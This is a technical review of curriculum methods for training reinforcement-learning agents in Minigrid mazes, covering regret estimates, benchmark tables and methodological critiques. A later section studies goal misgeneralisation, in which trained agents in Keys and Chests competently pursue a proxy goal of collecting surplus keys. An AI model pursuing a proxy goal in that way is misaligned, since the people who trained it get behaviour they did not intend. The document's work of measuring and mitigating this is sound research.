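Many Minigrid experiments vary the walls rather than the colour of the key. They train agents among randomly placed walls and test them zero-shot in mazes that people designed by hand. Most of these mazes have no keys or doors, only a goal to find. In the usual set-up, as *TRACED* (2025) describes it, training levels are 15 × 15 grids with up to 60 wall tiles, and the walls, start and goal are all placed at random. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch of tiles and only needs to turn and move forward.

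Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested agents on several hand-designed mazes, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, added more. These five make quite different demands:

- Sixteen Rooms has up to 16 rooms between the agent and the goal, so the agent has to find one gap after another.
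- Labyrinth is a spiral. The agent has to keep going round a long corridor with no goal in sight.
- Maze branches again and again, like a binary tree, and the agent has to back out of dead ends.
- LargeCorridor puts the goal at the end of one of several corridors, chosen at random for each attempt. After a wrong guess, the agent has to come back and try another.
- PerfectMaze is a generator that draws a new maze for each attempt. A maze is called perfect if exactly one route connects any two places in it.

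Any of this is seldom necessary when walls are placed at random, because they rarely join up. With 25 wall tiles placed at random, about 1 level in 560 million contains a straight wall that crosses the whole 13 × 13 interior with a single gap. With 50, about 1 in 29,000 does. In most random levels the agent can wander across open floor until the goal comes into view. A perfect maze of this size normally has 72 wall tiles, so a generator with a limit of 60 can't produce one.

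An agent can pass these tests without keeping track of dead ends. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their best agent roughly followed the right-hand rule, which means walking with a wall always on the right. In a perfect maze, this rule eventually reaches every cell. A full tour takes 192 forward moves plus turns, and the time limit is 250 steps, so such an agent may fail just because the goal comes late in the tour.

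### Choosing training levels by regret

Dennis and colleagues coined the term "unsupervised environment design" for the problem of choosing better training levels automatically. The designer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and an algorithm called the teacher chooses which levels the agent, called the student, trains on. Domain randomisation is the simplest case because it draws every level from one fixed generator, regardless of the student's progress.

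A teacher could pick the levels where the student scores worst, but it would soon settle on levels with no solution. Regret, the best possible score minus the student's, avoids this. Suppose the time limit is 250 steps, the reward formula is Minigrid's usual one, and the teacher has three levels to rank:

| Level | Best possible score | Student's results | Student's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
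| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 0.964 | always solves it, in 12 steps | 0.957 | 0.007 |
| Long wall with one gap, goal 30 steps away | 0.892 | solves 3 in 10, in 60 steps | 0.235 | 0.657 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | never solves it | 0 | 0 |

The long wall has the highest regret, followed by the open room and then the walled-in goal. A teacher that selected mazes for the lowest student score would choose the walled-in goal, where the student can learn nothing.

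Researchers usually estimate the best possible score, because they want methods that also work where no search program can find that score. But if the student has never got through the gap, an estimate based on its own results can't distinguish the maze with the long wall from the one with the walled-in goal.

The theoretical case for regret is a theorem by Dennis and colleagues. If some policy can solve every solvable level, then any policy that minimises its largest regret also solves them all. The theorem requires that scores for success differ from each other by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Minigrid's usual reward doesn't meet this condition, because successes range from 0.1 to nearly 1. Taking 200 more steps than necessary gives a regret of 0.72, while giving up on a maze whose shortest route is 200 steps gives a regret of only 0.28. A policy that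 minimises its largest regret could therefore give up on long mazes. A flat reward for every success, with no discount for delay, would meet the condition. The theorem also describes only the end point of training, which training isn't guaranteed to reach.

Regret can also stay high where there is nothing left to learn. In a T-maze, the student has to guess whether the goal is left or right. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the student averages 0 at best, and its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) mixed T-mazes with ordinary mazes and gave the teacher exact regret values. The student trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. The paper's remedy, ReMiDi, stops choosing levels that look the same to the student as ones it has already dealt with. With ReMiDi, the student solved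 more of the test mazes.

### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, to show what score is possible:

1. The teacher, itself a neural network, places the student, the goal and up to 50 walls on an empty grid.
2. The student and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the student's average score.
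4. Training adjusts the teacher and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the student to lower it.

Quick solutions earn more, so the estimate is highest for levels that the antagonist solves quickly and the student fails. As the student improves, the teacher has to build harder levels. But the teacher is hard to train because it places about fifty objects before it receives any reward, and the reward doesn't show which objects mattered.

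Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs no trained teacher. It draws random levels and keeps the useful ones. Jiang and colleagues' robust version works like this:

1. At random, the algorithm decides whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If it tries a new one, the student plays a random level without learning from it, and the algorithm estimates the regret.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the level goes into a store of up to 4,000 levels and replaces one with low priority.
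4. If it replays a level, the algorithm favours those with high estimates and those it hasn't checked lately. The student plays the level and learns from it, and the algorithm updates the estimate.

In the original version, the student also learned from the new levels. Without them it trains on less data, but all of that data comes from levels chosen for their regret, as the theoretical guarantee requires. For the mazes, Jiang and colleagues estimated regret using MaxMC, which is the highest score the student had ever achieved on the level minus the score its network currently predicted.

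*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After the student has learned from a stored level, the algorithm adds or removes a few walls or moves the goal. The student then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if its estimated regret is high. Training starts from empty rooms, so a long wall can grow a few tiles at a time instead of having to appear by chance. The method assumes that a small edit changes the regret only slightly.

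### Scores on the named mazes

In the 2020 experiment, PAIRED's students solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. The rates were 10% and 0% for students whose teacher looked for their lowest score, and students trained with domain randomisation solved neither maze. The experiment used five training runs per method and ten attempts per maze.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps on levels with at most 25 walls, and gave each agent 100 attempts at each test maze:

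| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | Original PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All eight test mazes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

(The original table calls these figures returns. But a return of 1.0 in Sixteen Rooms would mean reaching the goal in about 12 steps, so they are probably shares of attempts solved.)

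PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation overall. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED close to the replay methods, partly by rewarding the teacher and students for less predictable behaviour. In 2022, ACCEL's interquartile mean across the test mazes came close to 100%, while PLR's was below 80%. This measure leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so a method could fail completely in a quarter of them and still score 100%.

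### Key Minigrid

None of these mazes tests whether an agent can use a key. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces Key Minigrid, which adds one key and one locked door to the maze task. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and opens the door by facing it and taking a "use" action. It can observe whether it holds the key. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

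In most random levels, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. It needs the key only if the door blocks every route to the goal. Moving a door by one tile can therefore make an easy level much harder, which contradicts ACCEL's assumption that small edits have small effects.

In PAIRED, if neither the student nor the antagonist has learned to use the key, both fail any level that requires it. The estimated regret is then zero, so the teacher gets no reward for building such levels. PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on the test.

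Mead and colleagues' method has two parts. One is a generator called DEGen, which builds the level while the student explores it:

1. The student starts at a random place on a grid that is still undecided.
2. The teacher fills in each undecided tile in the student's 5 × 5 view with floor, wall, goal, key or door. It can place only one goal, one key and one door.
3. The student takes a step. If new tiles come into view, the teacher fills those in too.
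4. The teacher receives a reward for each group of tiles, based on the estimated regret over the student's next few steps.

The teacher therefore gets feedback much sooner on which tiles caused trouble, and it doesn't work on parts of the level that the student never observes.

The other part is a new estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage (MNA). It uses the student network's prediction, *V*, of its future score from each situation. For a stretch of *n* steps, the estimate is

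(highest prediction along the stretch) − (prediction at its end).

The full formula also counts any reward received on the way and discounts later scores. If the predictions over two steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the student seemed on course to score 0.8 before its predicted score fell to 0.2. MNA takes a weighted average over different values of *n*, averages the result over the episode, and sets it to 0 if the student has never solved the level. This last rule excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that the student can't solve yet.

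MaxMC, one of the two usual estimates, needs at least one high score on the level, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. The other, positive value loss (PVL), averages only the moments when the student did better than predicted, so it favours levels where the student does unexpectedly well over levels where it struggles.

Mead and colleagues tested agents on eight hand-designed levels in which the agent has to unlock the door. Two are versions of Sixteen Rooms, three have four rooms and three are branching mazes. They left out Labyrinth because the key would lie on the way. Besides domain randomisation, the baselines included PLR and ACCEL with each estimate, and sampling for learnability (SFL), which prioritises random levels that the student solves about half the time. Another baseline, Initial Gen, trains a teacher with MNA but builds the whole level in advance. Each method had eight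 training runs. The figures are percentages of attempts solved, and the averages for rooms and mazes come from the published results for each level.

| Method | All eight levels | Five room levels | Three mazes | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Gen | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 52 | 62 | 35 | 9 |
| SFL | 68 | 83 | 42 | 30 |
| PLR with PVL | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 29 | 32 | 24 | 9 |
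| PLR with MNA | 84 | 95 | 66 | 46 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 45 | 65 | 12 | 0 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 72 | 91 | 40 | 20 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 90 | 96 | 81 | 75 |
| DEGen with MNA | 93 | 99 | 83 | 63 |

Most of the improvement comes from MNA. Switching from MaxMC to MNA raised PLR from 29% to 84%, while DEGen beat ACCEL with MNA by only 3 points. The standard errors are 2 and 3 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. ACCEL with MNA also scored higher than PLR with MNA, which Mead and colleagues call the best baseline, and it did better on its worst level than DEGen did on its own worst level.

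DEGen's advantage was clearest when the training grids were larger and the test levels stayed the same. At 17 × 17 it tied with PLR plus MNA, at 78% against 77%. At 21 × 21 it scored 80%, PLR 43% and ACCEL 31%. On the smaller grids, DEGen took about 26 hours per run, while PLR and ACCEL took six or seven. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of training updates, so it isn't known how PLR and ACCEL would do with as much training time as DEGen.

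However, MNA did worse than MaxMC in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked tiles. ACCEL solved 21% of the test levels with MNA and 51% with MaxMC.

The failures in Key Minigrid probably have more to do with the key than with navigation. Agents trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 92% of attempts at three branching mazes without keys, and in 35% when the mazes had a locked door. But the two tasks used separately trained agents and the mazes aren't identical, so separate counts of keys collected and doors opened would be better evidence, as with the grey keys.

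### Tuning to a public set of mazes

Researchers have used some of these test mazes since 2020, and anyone can look at them while developing a method. Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings by average score on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, then reported results on the same three. They also searched up to 24 combinations of four settings that PLR has and domain randomisation lacks, so PLR had more chances to fit the test. Dennis and colleagues had used separate validation mazes, although these included another labyrinth and another maze.

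The published figures give a rough idea of how much the tuning mattered. Robust PLR led domain randomisation by 0.63 to 0.37 on the three mazes used for tuning, and by 0.62 to 0.38 on the other five. If tuning explained the advantage, the lead should have shrunk much more. Three of those five are variants of the tuning mazes, but robust PLR also led on the two random generators, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, by an average of 0.7 to 0.5.

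The choice of training generator is a more serious problem for the comparison. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 walls instead of 25, domain randomisation beat PAIRED. After 500 million steps, domain randomisation and the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes. Jiang and colleagues considered this setting too easy to tell the methods apart, so they used 25 walls for their main results. That is reasonable for comparing teachers, but the main results then come from a setting where random levels are unusually poor. The 2020 comparison was also uneven, because according to Jiang and colleagues it gave domain randomisation 25 walls while PAIRED could place 50.

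Jiang and colleagues reply that the effect of the wall limit shows why training levels need to adapt. A designer who doesn't know the test mazes can't know that 50 walls will work better than 25, and PLR made good use of the poorer generator. This is a fair argument for using PLR in case the generator is bad. But changing one number is much simpler than adding a teacher, and a new method ought to beat a baseline of domain randomisation with several wall limits.

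Domain randomisation's score on Labyrinth also rose, from 0% in 2020 to about 20% in 2021 and 51% in Mead and colleagues' experiment, although the method stayed the same. That experiment used about 3.9 billion training steps, roughly 16 times as many as in 2021. Across the eight mazes without keys, domain randomisation averaged 76%, compared with 75% for PLR with PVL, 83% for PLR with MaxMC and 96% for DEGen.

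Nearly all of that remaining deficit comes from three of the eight mazes, which are versions of the same spiral. Domain randomisation averaged 43% on these and 95% on the other five, where PLR with MaxMC averaged 96% and DEGen 100%. Without the spirals, the choice of training levels would appear to matter little. Eight mazes are too few to settle the question when three are so alike, and more attempts at the same mazes won't help.

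In Key Minigrid, domain randomisation beat PLR with either of its usual regret estimates, so choosing levels by a poor estimate can be worse than choosing at random. But with MNA, both replay methods beat domain randomisation by more than 30 points. Mead and colleagues didn't report a version of domain randomisation that placed the door across the only route more often, which would be the obvious way to tune it.

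Results from other recent test sets are also mixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) pairs hand-designed levels with tasks that involve a coloured object, such as a red key. On eleven of its mazes and spirals, when tasks and levels were sampled independently, domain randomisation scored 6% on one maze and zero on the other ten levels. Robust PLR scored 62% on that maze, 36% and 20% on two others, and at most 4% on the remaining eight. When the sampling linked tasks and levels, domain randomisation scored 28% on the same maze and robust PLR 20%, with a very wide margin of error. These mazes are still far from solved, and which method scores higher depends on the sampling.

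The latest result in favour of choosing levels comes from *PACE* (2026), a newer environment design method. After 246 million training steps, it had an interquartile mean of 96.4% on 12 hand-designed mazes, against 80.8% for PLR, the strongest baseline. It also succeeded in 72.3% of attempts on the largest version of PerfectMaze, significantly more than any baseline. The PerfectMaze result is less open to the worry about tuning, because the maze changes with each attempt and a researcher can't adjust a method to its particular walls. A method could still suit perfect mazes in general, for instance by encouraging the right-hand rule, so a random test set should draw on several generators.

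### Measuring the worst levels

An average over a large random test set can hide a rare kind of level that the agent always fails. This matters particularly for methods based on regret, which are designed to do well on the worst level and not just on average. Jiang and colleagues reported the lowest of ten scores on each track in a car-racing task, where robust PLR tended to do best, but gave no such figures for the mazes.

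In Key Minigrid, the winner by score on the worst of the eight levels differs from the winner by average score, as the table above shows. But the worst-level score depends heavily on the choice of levels. A steadier measure is conditional value at risk, the average score on the worst 1% or 5% of a large random sample of levels, after a search program has removed those with no solution.

The experimenter has to use one set of attempts to find the worst levels and another to score them. Suppose an agent solves every level with probability 0.9 and gets ten attempts at each. On the 1% of levels where it did worst, its measured success rate would be only about 58%, purely through bad luck. Playing those levels again would give a rate close to 90%. If the rate stays low the second time, the levels are hard for the agent, and looking at them may show what they have in common.

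An experimenter can run an agent on all 20,400 levels of the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid instead of sampling them, and list every level the agent fails, including those it trained on. The experimenter could also test every level from a Key Minigrid generator with few walls on a small grid. The interesting levels there are those in which the door blocks the only route.

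## Keys and Chests: new mazes solved for the wrong goal

Agents can fail a level for different reasons, which a list of failed levels doesn't show. In Key Minigrid, the most likely reason was that the agents had not learned to use the key. But an agent can also navigate a new maze, use keys correctly and still score badly because it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and call it goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new levels, but it uses them to pursue a proxy goal that earned nearly the same reward in training. This happens even though the reward function is correct throughout. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

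An unskilled agent and a skilled agent with the wrong goal can get the same score. Take a maze with ten keys and three chests, where each chest uses up one key and only opening a chest earns a point. One agent wanders until it finds a key and then a chest by chance, and scores 1. Another goes efficiently from key to key, collects all ten, has time left to open only one chest, and also scores 1. The first agent may just need more training. The second could have opened all three chests, but if collecting extra keys never lowered its score in training, more of the same training is unlikely to change its behaviour.

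To tell these agents apart, an experimenter has to record what they do between rewards. The most useful measure is the number of surplus keys, which are keys the agent picks up when it already holds enough for every remaining chest. A blundering agent picks up a few by accident, so the experimenter also has to compare the number with a random agent's, and the length of each walk to a key with the shortest route. Many surplus keys reached by short routes suggest a proxy goal. The in-distribution test should come first, as with new key colours.

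Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares how probable a recorded route is for an agent that pursues a goal with how probable it is for a simple device that reacts to the tile in front of it. If the reward is low but the route is more probable under goal pursuit, the agent has misgeneralised. They tried this on scripted routes in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for routes that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for routes that moved at random until they met a memorised path. Counting is more practical in a maze with keys, because the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, as they acknowledge, and the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be.

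### Twice as many chests as keys

Matthew Barnett suggested the Keys and Chests task in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting one of the Procgen games. The agent picks up a key by reaching it, and opens a chest by reaching it with a key in hand. It earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed the ratio. The agents used PPO, saw the maze as an image and had no memory. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so memorised layouts are unlikely to explain their behaviour on the test levels.

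In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The top right corner of the image showed the keys the agent held, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those.

Gathering keys was a good strategy in training because every key could open a chest, and chests were so common that the agent could concentrate on finding keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy goal partly because keys come up more often than rewards. Picking up a key earns no reward, but the agent could plausibly learn to seek keys through its critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future reward. Once the critic has learned that a key usually leads to a chest, its prediction rises as the agent approaches a key, and training can reinforce those steps before any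 chest opens.

The experiment showed the behaviour but didn't measure it precisely. Reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the paper doesn't count surplus keys, and some of the drop could come from chests being harder to find when there are fewer of them. The paper's results for the platform game CoinRun are more precise. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, and agents ran past it when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

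### Levels that reveal a proxy goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Keys and Chests as a grid world and varied this percentage over a much wider range. This report calls a level "revealing" (the paper's term is "distinguishing") if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still score below the best possible on the intended goal. In an ordinary level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one, so training there doesn't favour the intended goal over the proxy.

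The mazes measure 13 × 13 tiles, and each tile has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole board. An episode lasts at most 128 steps and ends early once the agent has opened as many chests as the keys and chests allow. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful and an agent that overvalues keys loses little. The levels that reveal this overvaluing have 10 keys and 3 chests, which leaves seven spare keys. This classification is approximate, because walls can cut off some keys, or all the keys may lie on the best route.

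The researchers varied α, the share of revealing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After 400 million training steps, they tested the agents on 256 levels from the generator with 10 keys and 3 chests.

Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until about 10% of training levels were revealing (α ≈ 10%), a surprisingly high threshold. The study's settings imply about 3.1 million training levels, so agents at α = 1% trained on about 31,000 revealing levels and still over-collected keys.

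These agents scored well on ordinary levels at every α except 100%. In the test levels, they carried a high number of keys on average where their score was low. There are only three chests on the board, so carrying more than three keys is pointless. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a proxy goal, since an agent that had trouble finding chests would also accumulate keys.

The score is an insensitive measure here because the training objective barely penalises delay. A chest opened on step *s* is worth 0.999^(*s* − 1). An agent that opens its three chests on steps 10, 20 and 30 earns 2.94. If it first collects surplus keys and opens the chests on steps 70, 80 and 90, it earns 2.77, only 6% less. A large drop therefore means that the agent ran out of time or neglected the chests, and a milder preference for keys could go unnoticed.

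The 10% threshold isn't a general rule either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar threshold in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, but about 1% was enough in a maze where it is usually on a dish. The observations in the dish maze had six identical layers showing the dish and only one showing the cheese. With one layer for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small α. The proxy's prominence in the observation can therefore matter as much as how often training exposes it.

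### Why rare levels hardly affect the average

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent with the intended goal averages 0.9 on every kind of level, while a key collector averages 0.9 on ordinary levels and 0.3 on revealing ones. If a fraction α of the training levels are revealing, the key collector's training average is 0.9 − 0.6α.

| Revealing share α | Intended goal | Key collector | Difference |
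|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 0.899994 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.8994 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 100% (the test) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The study trained the agent on batches of 256 levels. If scores on single levels have a standard deviation of 0.3, a batch average varies by about 0.02 by chance. That is three times the difference at 1% and a third of the difference at 10%. Small differences can still add up over many batches, but any improvement on ordinary levels has far more influence on what the agent learns.

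The first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this example. As before, R(π, C) is the average intended score of policy π over the levels in C. Write R\*(C) for the best average that any policy could reach, and suppose that training only ever gets within ε of it. A share β of the test levels are revealing by a margin *d*, meaning that some policy with a perfect proxy score falls more than *d* short of the best intended score there. The training levels contain a smaller share, α, of such levels. If α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly on the test levels and satisfies both

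R(π, C_train) ≥ R\*(C_train) − ε

and

R(π, C_test) < R\*(C_test) − β*d*.

This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. Training that stops within ε of the best average therefore can't rule out this policy.

The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy, and whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily. Longer training should make ε smaller, which fits the dish task, where domain randomisation at α = 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

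### What low regret would guarantee

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Write G(π, θ) for the regret of policy π on level θ. Suppose that training finds a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible:

max over θ of G(π, θ) ≤ min over π′ of [max over θ of G(π′, θ)] + ε.

Then, for any test set made up of levels from the same space,

R(π, C_test) ≥ R\*(C_test) − ε.

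An agent that sees the whole board could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum on the right of the first line is 0. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret on any test set. The key collector in the example has an average regret of 0.6 on revealing levels, so the theorem rules it out for any ε below 0.6, even if only one level in a million is revealing.

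This works without anyone knowing the proxy goal in advance, but the teacher must be able to produce levels that reveal it, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The guarantee also weakens if the agent sees only part of the board, which is Minigrid's default, because some regret may then be unavoidable, as in the T-mazes.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that train on high-regret levels. Level replay stores these levels, and ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. They ran each method once with exact regret and once with an estimate.

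The exact version requires the best possible score for every maze. At most three chests can open, so a program lists every order in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests, with a key available for each chest when it is opened. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ordered choices of keys, 6 orders for the chests and 5 ways to interleave them, or 21,600 sequences. The program adds up the shortest distances along each sequence and keeps the sequence with the highest discounted reward.

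With this calculation, ACCEL performed well at every positive α tested. At α = 0.001%, it would have seen only about 30 revealing levels among about 3 million new ones. These were enough because ACCEL could keep them and fill its store with edited copies, whereas at α = 0 it had no revealing levels to copy. The edits moved walls, keys and chests but never changed the number of keys or chests, so an edited copy of a revealing level was nearly always revealing too.

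The estimate, like MaxMC, replaces the best possible score with the agent's own best so far. With invented figures, the two calculations could rank a pair of levels like this:

| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

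Estimated regret favours ordinary levels over revealing ones, the reverse of exact regret. Where chests are scarce, an agent that collects keys seldom opens all three chests by chance, so its own record never includes the reward it missed. ACCEL therefore copies the ordinary levels. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation, which keeps the share of revealing levels at α. It also did worse than level replay with the same estimate, probably because editing amplified the error.

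In a further experiment, the last edit to each level gave it either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, with equal probability. ACCEL then filled its store with revealing levels even at α = 0, with either way of calculating regret. This result is useful, but it depends on a designer who thinks to vary the ratio of keys to chests. That designer could instead draw both numbers at random in every training level. This much simpler method would probably have worked as well, since domain randomisation worked once α reached about 10%.

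A better estimate would help designers who don't think of the ratio. The one by Mead and colleagues did well in Key Minigrid, but it relies on the critic's predictions instead of past scores, which could be a weakness here. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic in CoinRun predicted high reward near the end of the level, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. If a critic overvalued keys in the same way, its predictions would show little wrong with an agent that collects too many, and the estimate could again miss the levels that reveal the problem.

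### Wanting keys, or a habit that fitted training

The rule "go to the nearest object you can use" could explain much of these agents' behaviour more simply than a preference for keys. An agent following this rule treats keys and chests alike. It does well when chests outnumber keys, but when keys outnumber chests it picks up many keys because they are usually closer.

Langosco and colleagues say their agent went out of its way for keys, which counts against the nearest-object rule, but they don't report how often it passed a chest to do so. Two small levels would be more informative. In both, the agent picks up a key in the only corridor out of its starting room, then chooses between a chest and a second key in opposite directions.

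| Distances from the agent | Opens chests fast | Collects keys first | Takes the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest 3 steps, key 8 steps | chest | key | chest |
| Key 3 steps, chest 8 steps | chest | key | key |

Both levels are needed because an agent following the nearest-object rule appears to pursue the intended goal when the chest is nearby and to collect keys when the key is nearby.

The standard test also changes more than the number of surplus keys. In a training level with 3 keys and 10 chests, at least eight chests remain on the board while the agent is playing, and it never holds more than three keys. The test levels start with three chests, and the agent can end up holding ten keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give each held key its own cell in the observation, so most of those cells stay empty throughout training if it includes no revealing levels. An agent holding six keys may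 behave oddly just because its network has never received such an input.

Other combinations separate these changes:

| Keys | Chests | Surplus keys | New compared with ordinary training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | few chests |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | many keys, possibly many in hand |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | few chests, one useless key |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | few chests, many keys, most of them useless |

If an agent already does badly with three keys and three chests, it has trouble with scarce chests, which can explain its score without a preference for keys. If it does well on that level and with ten keys and ten chests, but fails when there are more keys than chests, the case for a proxy goal is much stronger. These comparisons should again use regret.

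An experimenter could then measure how far out of its way the agent will go for a useless key, for example by keeping the maze fixed and moving only that key one step further from the chest each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar with cheese, testing agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese lay. They found that even some otherwise robust agents had blind spots. In the key test, an agent that takes a detour of 2 steps but not 20 has a weak preference for the key. An agent that takes a detour of any length, and finds another route when a wall blocks its usual one, behaves much more like something with a goal.

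Even then, "wants keys" would describe the agent's behaviour and not necessarily anything inside the network. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although its critic, the part that predicts reward, predicted the most reward just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies, so the agent had no single goal.

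### Follow-ups from 2026

One way past this problem is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees on DistShift, a small grid world with lava to avoid. The tree solved its training level, but reading it showed that it hadn't learned to head for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The study presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a capability failure, since the agent isn't competently pursuing any other goal. The method is still useful, because a tree trained on Keys and Chests could show directly whether the agent compares the keys it holds with the chests that remain.

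Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences from behaviour instead. They trained PPO agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on another object. Afterwards each agent played 100 episodes with every possible pair from 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

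1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. The choices were fairly consistent for agents that had never had to choose between two rewarding objects.

These agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. An earlier maze agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line, favoured colour and chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows evidently depends on details of the objects and the training, so a designer can't assume it will be the same each time.

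Brown and Young also found that agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. If the same holds in Keys and Chests, an agent retrained on levels with few chests could keep some of its old preference for keys and would need testing again. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because each episode ended at the first object reached and no object helped the agent get another. They also trained each agent only once, with a single algorithm.

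Their scoring method would suit Keys and Chests if the experimenter fitted separate scores for each number of keys the agent holds. An agent with the intended goal should prefer a key to a chest when it holds no keys, and stop seeking keys once it has enough for the remaining chests. An agent whose preference for keys stays the same has learned to collect them whether or not it needs them to open chests.

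## Hidden keys and changed locks

In most of the tests so far, an agent that had learned the right rule could solve a new level at the first attempt. Suppose a room contains a blue key and a green key, and before the agent arrives, a coin flip decides which one opens the door. Nothing in the room shows the result, so even a perfect agent will pick up the wrong key first in half of these levels. Only its later choices are evidence of its skill. If the first key fails, it should try the other, and when the same level starts again it should go straight to the one that worked.

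Adaptation means using experience from the test itself. Tests of adaptation relax the zero-shot conditions in one of two ways. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the network's weights fixed but carries its memory over from one episode to the next. The other kind of test continues training after the task has changed. Both produce a curve rather than a single score, because they measure how quickly the agent improves after a poor start.

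### A room with an invisible key

Dark Key-Door is a common test for in-context agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) uses an empty room of 10 × 10 tiles in which the agent observes only its own coordinates. An invisible key and an invisible door can each be on any of the 100 tiles, which gives 10,000 combinations. In each 100-step episode, the agent earns a reward of 1 for picking up the key and then 1 for every step it spends on the door tile. Schmied and colleagues trained on 80 combinations and tested on 20 others, with 40 episodes for each test combination.

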